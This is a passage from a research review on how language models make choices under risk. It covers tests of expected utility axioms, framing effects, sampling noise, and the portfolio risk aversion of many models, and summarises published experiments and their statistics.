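GPT-4o behaved similarly in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025). People typically valued a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $14 and a 95 per cent chance at $78, while GPT-4o gave the exact expected values, $5 and $95. However, LLMs do not always weight probabilities linearly. In a different gambling task, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) estimated that every model tested distorted probabilities more than people did. The models chose as if likely events were even likelier than stated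 and unlikely ones even less likely.

Qwen3-4B also showed strong ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. It had to choose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in an unspecified mixture. Drawing a red ball from either urn won the same prize. Most of the models tested chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people do. Olmo 3 Instruct appeared neutral only because its choices followed the order in which the prompt listed the urns.

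The four axioms allow this preference because they cover only known probabilities. Savage's theory rules it out if someone holds it for both colours. They would strictly prefer the known urn whether red or black wins, so they would have to think each colour has less than a 50 per cent chance in the other urn, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

*Sparks of Rationality* offered only bets on red, but a test of Savage's theory also needs bets on the other color. Without them, a model that always picks the known urn may still fit the theory, because it may be acting as if the other urn held few red balls, or treating the urns as equal and breaking the tie the same way every time. Among people, too, the conflict with Savage's theory may be milder than Ellsberg's example suggests. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, found that people's choices were as consistent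 with expected utility under unknown probabilities as under known ones.

Qwen3-4B stopped gambling when the prompt told it to pretend to be a frightened person, even if the prompt asked only for mild fear. When the prompt asked for anger instead, the model took gambles worth less than the sure sum. Adding a "fear" direction, derived from emotional text, to the model's internal activations reduced gambling more gradually, and the model still gambled more when the gamble's expected value was higher.

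Refusing every gamble in the sure-sum test is cautious but consistent with expected utility theory. A chooser with square-root utility would do the same, because no gamble offered more than a 70 per cent chance of winning or an expected value more than 15 per cent above the sure sum. The written reasoning suggests that models treated the fear prompt as an instruction, in effect a new goal. Qwen3-8B, for example, wrote that the user wanted it to act scared, then worked out what a scared person would choose.

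In a second test, the model prompted to act frightened refused every coin toss offered, including one between winning $14 and losing $5. These refusals are harder to defend. By Rabin's argument, a risk-averse expected utility maximiser who refused that toss at every level of wealth would also have to refuse a toss between losing $30 and winning any amount. The emotional prompts still lowered the overall axiom score only modestly, so a model can pass most consistency tests even when a sentence in the prompt determines how much risk it takes.

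### Transitivity in ten Llama models

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) sampled repeated answers from ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 instead of taking only the top-scoring token. Five versions were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were chat or instruct models, trained further to follow instructions.

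The gambles came from earlier experiments on people. One set runs from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with each step giving up 25 cents for a slightly better chance. Such sets can produce cycles of preference if a chooser compares neighbouring gambles by prize but distant ones by odds. Each model compared every pair in five sets, in both orders, in six number formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices across the models. The models had to answer with a single token, so none could reason first.

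Transitivity has no single definition for choices that vary from one reply to the next. Song and colleagues used two:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity** concerns majorities. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least half the time.
- **The mixture model** supposes that the model draws a complete, transitive ranking at random before each choice. With P(AB) for the probability of picking A over B, this requires P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1.

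Either condition can hold without the other. A chooser that draws one of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B with equal chances picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These majorities form a cycle although every ranking is transitive. Conversely, probabilities of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C involve no cycle but break the mixture condition, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1.

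Across 600 statistical comparisons, Song and colleagues found 11 with substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Ten concerned the mixture condition, so only one suggested a cycle of majorities. Six occurred when the prompt gave probabilities as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize. A few of the 11 may be due to chance, because evidence counted as "substantial" if the data fit the unrestricted model only about three times as well as one that assumes transitivity.

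The base models' lack of violations is only weak evidence that they have coherent preferences. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders of each pair, so a model that always answered "Gamble 1" would appear to pick every gamble half the time and would pass both tests. Chat and instruct models may fail more often partly because they respond more to the gambles themselves. Song and colleagues suspect that these models' additional training explains the difference, but they could not establish the cause.

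### Paying more for a worse game

The St. Petersburg game produced clearer contradictions in newer models. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then $2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, which is infinite. Yet people offer only small sums to play, which risk aversion can explain. With logarithmic utility, for example, the game is worth the same as a sure $4.

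In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly with reasoning switched off. The median bid was $20 at temperature 0 and $10 at temperature 0.7, and only two or three models named an infinite sum.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of $2²⁰ if heads never came up. Each of the 20 tosses adds $1 to the expected value, and the no-heads case adds another $1, for a total of $21. Most models bid exactly $21.

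The shortened game pays the same as the original if heads comes up within 20 tosses, and at most half as much otherwise. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore value the original at least as highly. At temperature 0.7, at least half of the 28 models bid $10 or less for the original, and 26 bid $21 or more for the shortened game. At least 12 models therefore bid more than twice as much for the worse game, which is inconsistent with any increasing utility function.

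Poor arithmetic does not explain the contradiction. Huang and colleagues excluded models that could not work out the game's expected value, and 23 of the 28 still made finite bids for the original game when first asked for that value. The models seem to have bid the expected value when it was finite and a conventional small sum when it was infinite. They were asked only what they were "willing to pay", which left the goal unspecified, and many bid as if they had a different goal in each game.

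Telling the models to imagine being human left about two-thirds of their response patterns unchanged. When they had $10,000 and could play 100 times, about half bid $100 a game, staking all of it. A player who did this would end up losing money about 98% of the time.

### When random choice looks like a violation

Noise can produce the Allais pattern even when a chooser's preferences satisfy independence. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) analyses this problem for experiments on people, and the problem applies equally to models that sample their answers.

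Suppose a chooser adds a random error to the expected utility of each option and takes the larger total. In the common-ratio example, the second question cuts every chance of winning to a quarter. That shrinks the gap in expected utility to a quarter as well, but the errors stay the same size, so the choices move towards 50–50. With the softmax formula, the numbers might look like this:

| Question | Picks the $3,000 option | Picks the $4,000 option |
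| --- | --- | --- |
| $3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of $4,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000 | 59% | 41% |

If the two answers are independent, 33 per cent of the pairs show the Allais switch and 12 per cent show the reverse, even though the same utility function underlies every pair. If the chooser leans towards the $4,000 gamble instead, the reverse switch is more common.

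The bias depends on where the noise enters. Someone who draws a new utility function before each choice, and then applies it exactly, has the same choice frequencies in both questions. Sampling from a language model looks more like adding a random error to each option's expected utility, because softmax sampling is mathematically equivalent to adding a random error to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest result. The match is exact only if the token scores are proportional to expected utility.

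Earlier researchers proposed avoiding the problem by asking people to value lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic Allais effect that way. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that valuations can be biased too. They recommend a stricter test of choices, which counts a violation only if the majority choice changes between the two questions, because additive noise can weaken a majority but cannot reverse it. By this standard, 41 per cent of 143 human studies show the common-ratio effect and 7 per cent show the reverse. An earlier survey using a looser standard found evidence of the effect in 78 per cent.

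The objection about noise is most serious for the earliest result on models, that of text-davinci-003. The model departed from independence in the direction that noise would produce in a chooser who leans towards the gamble, so the result is convincing only if its majority choice changed. The objection is weaker against the typically human answers that Bini and colleagues report, because they count a model as human-like on a question only if more than half of its 100 replies fit the pattern. On their gain-and-loss question, independent noise could produce the human pair of answers at most a quarter of the time. GPT-4 at temperature 0 and the models in *Sparks of Rationality* had no such sampling noise, though a small change of wording might still change their choice between nearly tied options.

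A better approach is to estimate the noise along with the preferences. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, does this with a parameter α that multiplies each option's expected utility inside the softmax formula. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the chooser picks the best option more reliably. In trials with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raising the temperature had a detectable effect on α in only two of four combinations of model and task. Helzner also points out that a genuine Allais switch need not mean that independence has failed. The philosopher Isaac Levi explained the switch by dropping the assumption that people can compare every pair of options.

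Sampling noise matters less for most of the newest models. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 units of a game currency and a smaller sure amount, and estimated the sure amount at which each model was indifferent. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation of this amount was at most 0.034 units for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, compared with 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. Claude's estimated amount also changed by up to 1.46 units depending on whether all the sure amounts appeared in one conversation or in separate ones. Every gamble in the study had even odds, so the results do not show whether these models would satisfy independence when the probabilities change.

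## Gambles put to weaker and stronger models

Two studies published in 2026 seem to disagree about whether better language models follow expected utility theory more closely. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, found that reasoning models chose between gambles almost exactly as an expected-value maximiser would, while conversational models did not. Bini and colleagues found that newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, and fewer answers that the study counted as rational under expected utility theory. They tested different kinds of model and used different standards of rationality. The gambles also differed. In every pair in the first study, one option has a higher expected value, but in the second study's question about gains and losses, both options have the same expected value.

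### A competence test in 2024

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) started with nine models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. They looked for the sure sum that each model valued the same as a given gamble. This only makes sense if a model that accepts one sure sum also accepts every larger one, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo met that condition.

When gambling over gains, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo distorted the probabilities, and both were less risk-averse than people. Over losses, GPT-4 avoided risk, whereas GPT-4 Turbo sought it, as people tend to, and overweighted small chances of a loss even more than people do.

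### Three pairs of gambles

Ge and colleagues tested 20 models and 360 people in the United States on three pairs of gambles. Each pair appeared once with gains and once with losses, so "a 33 per cent chance of $100" became a 33 per cent chance of losing $100. They gave the models the options in both orders and asked them every question ten times.

| Option A | Option B | Expected values | Better option for gains | Better option for losses |
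| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 | A | B |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for sure | $4,000 and $3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 | B | A |

An expected-value maximiser always takes the option in the last two columns. The researchers correlated its choices with each model's across all the questions. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading reasoning models in the study, had correlations between 0.86 and 1. The conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were below 0.5. People were at only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. The conversational models did not closely match people either. Of all seven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human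 answers, at 0.42.

A chooser can have a low correlation with the expected-value maximiser and still be coherent. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of any sum won, and falls in proportion to any sum lost. This person would choose option B in all three questions about gains and agree with the expected-value maximiser on all three about losses. One utility function explains all six choices, yet their correlation with the expected-value maximiser would be 0.45, within the range of the conversational models.

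The effect of the order of the options is better evidence of incoherence. Reasoning models chose nearly the same way whichever option came first, but the order strongly influenced the conversational models, much more than it influenced people. A choice that reverses when the same two options swap places violates invariance, and no attitude to risk can explain it.

The results on gains and losses are harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues call a chooser consistent if it picks A for gains as often as it picks B for losses. An expected-value maximiser meets this standard, because turning every gain into a loss reverses the ranking. But expected utility theory does not require mirror-image choices, because winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different outcomes. Someone who takes the sure $3,500, and would also rather lose $3,500 for sure than risk losing $5,000, is simply risk-averse. This measure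 classes that person as completely inconsistent, while someone who plays safe with gains and gambles with losses, as people typically do, counts as consistent. This may partly explain why people appeared less sensitive to framing than conversational models, which surprised the researchers.

### Stated odds and past results

In another condition, the models saw no odds, only a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. All seven leading models then chose less like an expected-value maximiser and more like people. The shift was large for the conversational models, small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and somewhat bigger for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller open-weight reasoning models also shifted a lot. People, by contrast, chose more like an expected-value maximiser in this condition.

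The lists were far too short to strain the models' memory, and many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20. They seem to have trouble extracting the odds from a list.

Choosing differently in this condition does not in itself violate invariance, because a history contains less information than the odds. If a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $7 is played 20 times, for example, there is a 12 per cent chance that the prize never comes up. A chooser who saw that history would have good reason to think the gamble worthless.

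### Evidence from paired models

Leading reasoning and conversational models differ in many ways, so Ge and colleagues also compared open-weight models that come in both versions. They summarised each model's choices with a formula that includes a "decisiveness" parameter, which they limited to values between 0.01 and 1,000. At the bottom of the range the model chooses almost at random, and near the top it almost always takes the option that the formula rates higher. These are the values for questions with stated odds:

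| Model, before and after the arrow | Decisiveness with gains | Decisiveness with losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Instruct → Math | 57 → 1,000 | 0.01 → 403 |
| Qwen3 30B, Instruct → Thinking | 56 → 726 | 0.01 → 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Instruct → Think | 215 → 1,000 | 121 → 1,000 |

In each pair, the version with more training in mathematical reasoning was more decisive, and its choices were closer to those of an expected-value maximiser. The researchers conclude that this training is a key difference between the two groups.

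The exact values are not very reliable, because three pairs of gambles cannot determine a utility function. With one version of the formula, the estimated exponent of people's utility curve was 0.87, which is close to a straight line. With another, it was 0.04, which means extreme risk aversion.

The Olmo pair also complicates the conclusion, because the Instruct version had gone through reasoning training too. Its developers built it from an early checkpoint of the Think version, which already had decisiveness values of 1,000 and 509. After the first stage of Instruct training, the values fell to 309 and 130. So a model can lose much of the behaviour after reasoning training, perhaps because it no longer writes out its reasoning before it answers.

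### Sixteen questions from psychology

The six preference questions that Bini and colleagues asked belong to a set of 16 from well-known experiments on people. The other ten concern beliefs and test for errors such as expecting tails after a run of heads or trusting a small sample as much as a large one. The 12 models date from 2022 to 2024, and none is a reasoning model. For each of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, the study tested a large model, a smaller one from the same generation and an older one.

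The researchers classified every answer as rational, human-like or neither. The table shows how the shares of rational and human-like answers differed between models, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newer models, compared with older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger models, compared with smaller | −33 | +22 (not significant) | +24 | −16 |

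Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rational answer most of the time on all ten questions about beliefs, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. On the six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Haiku gave the rational answer most of the time on three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus on none.

The belief questions have answers that a model can work out, so it makes sense that more capable models did better on them. The result on preferences is less certain because it rests on only six questions. One of those involves no risk and tests whether a model discounts future money at a steady rate, which expected utility theory doesn't cover.

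Two longer tasks gave a similar picture. In one, models with image input saw a chart of a series in which each value depends partly on the one before it,

xₜ = μ + ρ · xₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where ρ is the share of a value that carries over to the next and ε is random noise. When GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the next value, they behaved as if they knew ρ fairly accurately. Their smaller counterparts overestimated it, as people do. The large models overestimated it too when they forecast five steps ahead.

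In the other task, the models decided how much to invest in a stock after seeing its price chart. People tend to invest more when the most eye-catching parts of the chart show high returns. Bini and colleagues report that larger models were more human-like, but this was largely because the smaller models tended to invest less in such cases. Adding up the published coefficients gives a slightly negative response for the large GPT and Gemini models and a positive one only for Claude 3 Opus.

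### Model generation and written reasoning

The age of the models explains some of the conflict. Mikaelson and colleagues also gave their choice between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens to 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with built-in reasoning switched off. Among the full-size models, the sure amount treated as equal to the gamble rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The offers went up in whole tokens, so a risk-neutral model that switches between 9 and 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5. OpenAI's models therefore moved towards expected value over these generations, even without reasoning.

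Some newer models do not fit this trend. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 was clearly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but accepted about 8 per cent less than the expected value when it was worth $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the discount grew from 10 to 24 per cent. Such risk aversion does not necessarily violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

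Ge and colleagues found that larger open-weight models generally resembled both people and the expected-value maximiser more than smaller ones did. Bini and colleagues could not have found both resemblances on a single question, because they put each answer in only one category. According to *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), successive OpenAI models took more risks in a gambling task and eventually gave losses less weight than equal gains, whereas people give losses more.

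Whether a model can write out its reasoning before answering also matters. Bini and colleagues gave the models a template that asked for the choice first, then a confidence level and a short explanation, and allowed no other comments, so a conversational model had to choose before writing any calculation. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, a reasoning model could work through the problem before giving its answer, even when the prompt asked for a single letter.

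*Sparks of Rationality* provides the cleanest evidence on the effect of reasoning. The same Qwen3 models complied with the axioms more often with reasoning switched on. Mikaelson and colleagues likewise found that early models were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt asked them to explain their thinking first. Asking for an explanation after the answer is less reliable. When Ge and colleagues asked for the letter of the chosen option and an explanation, most models came closer to expected value if the explanation was one sentence long, but often moved away again if it had to be mathematical.

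Reasoning does not always remove framing effects. Payne wrote new stories in which a decision-maker picks a safe, moderate or risky option. In a border dispute, the five models together took the safe option 68 per cent of the time when the story was about gaining territory and 25 per cent when it was about losing it. The reasoning models o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking showed the effect too and were no less susceptible overall than the others. In a story about changing careers, all five models were instead more cautious when facing a loss.

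Some of these stories changed more than the wording. In one sports story the game is tied, and in the other the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. The models mostly chose a guaranteed small lead when the game was tied and the biggest gamble when the team was behind. A coach who cares only about winning should take a guaranteed lead in a tied game, and has little to lose by gambling when far behind. Winning is a coherent goal, so the switch does not violate expected utility theory.

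### Familiar questions and tied options

A model's training text may include the classic questions many times, along with the typical human answers. Newer and larger models could appear more human-like simply because they have memorized those answers better. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) provides some support for this idea. It tested a decision model called Jev on a classic framing problem and on an edited version. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability that Jev assigned to the risky option by 34 percentage points on average in the original problem, but lowered it by 11 points in the edited version.

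Jev's final choices changed much less than its probabilities. It took the risky option in only 15 of 500 replies to the original loss version, and never in the edited problem. Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, since Payne found strong framing effects in stories that no model could have seen.

In each of these framing problems, the options have the same expected value. This is true of the sure outcome and the gamble in Jev's problem, and of the three options in each of Payne's stories. It is also true of the gain-and-loss question from Bini and colleagues, where the sure option leaves the chooser with $1,500 in both versions and the gamble leaves them with $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure sum in the first version and the gamble in the second in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B took the sure sum in both versions.

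This switch breaks invariance, because only the description changed. But a risk-neutral chooser is indifferent in both versions and can let the wording decide without losing anything, so one utility function still fits the answers. The test would be stricter if the sure gain and the sure loss were each $490 instead of $500, which would leave the chooser with $1,490 in the first version and $1,510 in the second. No utility function that increases with money fits someone who takes the $1,490 over the gamble but takes the gamble over the $1,510.

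A model that calculates expected values can therefore look rational in one study and human-like in the other. It can use them to answer every question in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, but not the gain-and-loss question. If it gambled in both the gain and loss versions, it would satisfy invariance but still fail Bini and colleagues' standard. A consistently cautious model would meet that standard but do badly in the other study.

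### Advice that depends on the wording

If capable models are unaffected by wording mainly when a calculation can settle the choice, it should still affect them when there is nothing to calculate. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 decisions in health, finance, careers and consumer law. One version of a prompt might give an 80 per cent chance of success and the other a 20 per cent chance of not succeeding. The seven models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

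The recommendation changed in 32.4 per cent of the comparisons. Only 0.63 per cent went from recommending the action to advising against it. In most of the other changes, the model went from uncertain to advising against the action, or from recommending it to uncertain, once the prompt included a mention of failure.

More capable models were not reliably more consistent. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63 per cent of cases, but GPT-5 did so in 33 per cent, more often than the older, smaller GPT-4.1-mini at 29 per cent. Answers to the two wordings differed much more than repeated answers to the same wording, so random variation does not explain the changes. The changes violate invariance whatever the user's goal, because the two prompts contain the same probability.

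In a follow-up test, putting the probability into one standard form reduced the changes from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent. Users can easily do this, but it removes the difference in wording without making the model less sensitive to such differences.

### Telling a model to follow expected utility

As a more direct remedy, Bini and colleagues told each model to answer as a rational investor would, on the basis of expected utility. Averaged over the 12 models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 points for beliefs. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share by 3.9 points for preferences and had no clear effect for beliefs.

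Longer instructions were no better. The researchers added a four-step procedure, in which the model lists the possible levels of wealth, assigns each a utility, weights the utilities by probability and adds them up. On three questions from Kahneman and Tversky's work, this produced no significant improvement over the single sentence. Adding a summary of typical human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, reduced the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points and increased the share of human-like ones by 20.

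With the one-sentence prompt, the models more often described their reasoning as analytical, and this shift statistically accounted for nearly all of the prompt's effect on preferences. The researchers take this as evidence that the prompt works partly by changing how the models reason. But the template placed the description after the choice, so it may only be a label for a decision the model had already made.

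Ross and colleagues also had trouble changing GPT-4's behaviour through prompts. Telling it to be risk-averse, or not to be, barely changed its choices about gains and sometimes moved its choices about losses in the wrong direction. Asking it to reason step by step did not make it noticeably more rational. A single worked example shifted its behaviour as intended, but when the prompt contained one example with a gain and one with a loss, GPT-4 mixed them up.

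Part of the problem is that the instruction to "use expected utility" leaves the model to choose a utility function. Even the four-step procedure specified only a "globally concave" one, which means the model should be risk-averse but not by how much.

Stating the goal has a clearer effect. Mikaelson and colleagues found that in some realistic scenarios, such as one about agricultural policy, most of the instability in the models' choices came from adding a sentence that told them to maximise a particular quantity. Payne rewrote the story problems as pure mathematics, with a value function that made every point worth the same. GPT-4o and o3 then calculated that the three options were equally good and gave indifference as their answer every time, for both gains and losses. The framing effect did not return when Payne made them pick an option. Inability to do the arithmetic therefore does not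 explain why GPT-4o, a conversational model, had shown one of the largest framing effects in the sports story.

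## Choosing a portfolio when no goal is given

People who ask for help with an investment rarely say how much return they would give up to reduce risk, so a model that answers has to supply its own risk attitude. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster measured this attitude in twelve conversational models available in June 2026. Their prompt gives the expected return and standard deviation (how widely returns vary around their average) of two options for an annual portfolio, but no goal. The model must reply with the letter of the option it prefers.

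One possible menu within their range is this:

- Option A has an expected return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 per cent.
- Option B has an expected return of 15 per cent and a standard deviation of 35 per cent.

A cautious investor could choose A and a bolder one could choose B, so neither choice is a mistake. But researchers can test whether a model's choices from many such menus fit a single utility function.

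### From token scores to utilities

To read utilities from token scores, Buchanan and Foster rely on the equivalence between softmax sampling and picking the option with the highest utility after adding random noise. Let zᵢ be the score of option i and T the temperature, and suppose that the chooser's utility on each occasion is

Uᵢ = zᵢ + T · εᵢ.

The errors εᵢ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which means that each falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). The chance that option i has the highest total follows in three steps:

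1. Hold εᵢ fixed at some value ε. A rival option j loses if εⱼ is below ε + (zᵢ − zⱼ)/T, which happens with probability exp(−exp(−ε) · exp((zⱼ − zᵢ)/T)).
2. Multiply these probabilities for all rivals, then multiply by the density of ε itself, exp(−ε) · exp(−exp(−ε)). The product is exp(−ε) · exp(−K · exp(−ε)), where K = Σⱼ exp((zⱼ − zᵢ)/T) and the sum includes option i.
3. Integrate over all values of ε. Substituting t = exp(−ε) turns the integral into that of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K.

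1/K is given by the softmax formula, exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). Economists have long used this random utility model to infer people's utilities from their choices. With an open-weight language model, they can read the scores zᵢ directly.

For two options the formula depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_B − z_A)/T)).

The utility function that Buchanan and Foster fitted to Qwen3 14B implies a gap of 2.0 in favour of B on the menu above, so the model would choose B 88 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 73 per cent at T = 2.

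The equivalence is exact, but it follows from softmax alone and doesn't depend on the model having preferences. It would also hold for a model asked to name the capital of France. To treat differences in score as differences in utility, Buchanan and Foster must also assume that scores rise in proportion to what the options are worth to the model, by the same factor in every prompt. Their tests check whether the scores behave this way.

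### Six tests of the scores

Because models often favour one position, Buchanan and Foster presented each menu twice, with the assets swapped the second time. Suppose an asset's merits add 1.0 to its score and being listed first adds 0.5. The first option then leads by 1.5 in one version and trails by 0.5 in the other. Half the difference between those two figures is 1.0, the part due to the asset itself. Most of the tests use scores corrected in this way:

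- Completeness is the share of probability that falls on the permitted letters. Ten models scored at least 0.96, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.90 and Llama 3.1 70B 0.76.
- Monotonicity requires a model to favour an asset with both a higher return and a lower standard deviation. Every model scored 1.
- Continuity concerns an asset that improves in small steps from worse than a fixed alternative to better. The odds must pass through 50–50 on the way. Every model scored 1.
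- Transitivity compares three assets in pairs, with each pair on its own menu.
- Reflexivity requires equal probabilities for "A" and "B" when both letters describe the same asset.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding a third asset, worse than both others, leave the odds between the original two unchanged.

| Model | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
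| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
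| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

Some of the perfect scores are stronger evidence than others. A model choosing at random would pass the monotonicity test about half the time, so a score of 1 is informative. The continuity test is much easier. It includes only paths whose two ends the model already ranks on opposite sides of the fixed asset, so a model fails only if all the points in between fall on the same side. Completeness, as defined here, mainly measures whether the model follows the instruction to answer with a letter.

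The transitivity scores are corrected for position, so a user who asks each question once may see more cycles. Claude Haiku 4.5's low score may be partly due to chance. Anthropic does not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers had to estimate each probability from 25 replies.

In the reflexivity test, most models chose the same letter almost every time. GPT-4o scored 0.009, which means it chose one letter more than 99 per cent of the time. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, because the buyer gets the same asset either way. But their appendix shows that position also matters when the assets differ. They counted how often the seven open-weight models picked the same letter after the two assets swapped places, and so chose a different asset. This never happened when one asset was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 per cent of menus where more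 return came with more risk, and in 42 per cent of those where the two assets had equal estimated utility.

### Odds between options and the independence axiom

Suppose a model picks B over A 80 per cent of the time, odds of four to one, and is then also offered option C, which has an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 40 per cent. C is worse than A and B on both measures. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, B should still be four times as likely as A. An index of 0.5 means that the odds have changed by a factor of three, for example to twelve to one. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means that they changed by a factor of about 15.

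The condition on irrelevant alternatives differs from the independence axiom, despite the similar name. It requires the odds between two options to stay the same when the menu grows. Under the axiom, a chooser who prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it after both are mixed with a third. A model whose odds of choosing B over A go from four to one to twelve to one violates the condition but still ranks B above A, and an expected utility function can still represent that ranking. Conversely, the buyer who gives the better prize in a coin toss a weight of only 40 per cent breaks the axiom, but if Gumbel errors were added to the buyer's values, the choice odds would satisfy the condition on irrelevant alternatives. The portfolio menus never mix lotteries, so they do not test the axiom.

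A more serious failure would be to switch from B to A because C is also an option. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that adding or removing irrelevant options significantly influenced the preferences of the models it tested.

High scores on this test can also reflect weak preferences. A model that answered at random would score 1 on both reflexivity and irrelevant alternatives. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score on both, but its choices are among the least decisive. On the example menu, its fitted utility function implies that it would choose A only 53 per cent of the time. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the same sensitivity to position causes both kinds of failure, but the two scores are only weakly correlated across their twelve models, at about 0.24.

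### How much risk each model accepts

To measure risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster assume that a return of x per cent has a utility of x − βx². The expected utility of an asset with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is then

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

A positive β means risk aversion, and zero means only the expected return matters. In the example, B's expected return is 7 points higher, but its σ² + μ² is 1,450, compared with 289 for A. B is therefore better for anyone whose β is below 7/1,161, or about 0.006.

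| Developer | Estimated β |
| --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 14B 0.003, Qwen3 8B 0.003 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 0.004, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.005 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.004, Gemma 4 31B 0.004, Gemma 2 9B 0.008 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini 0.004, GPT-4o 0.007 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B 0.005, Llama 3.1 8B 0.009 |
| Mistral AI | Ministral 3 8B 0.011 |

All twelve models were risk-averse, and four would lean towards A. A client who wanted the highest expected return would therefore often get the wrong asset. Models from the same company can differ in risk aversion by nearly a factor of two, so the developer is a poor guide to how cautious a model is.

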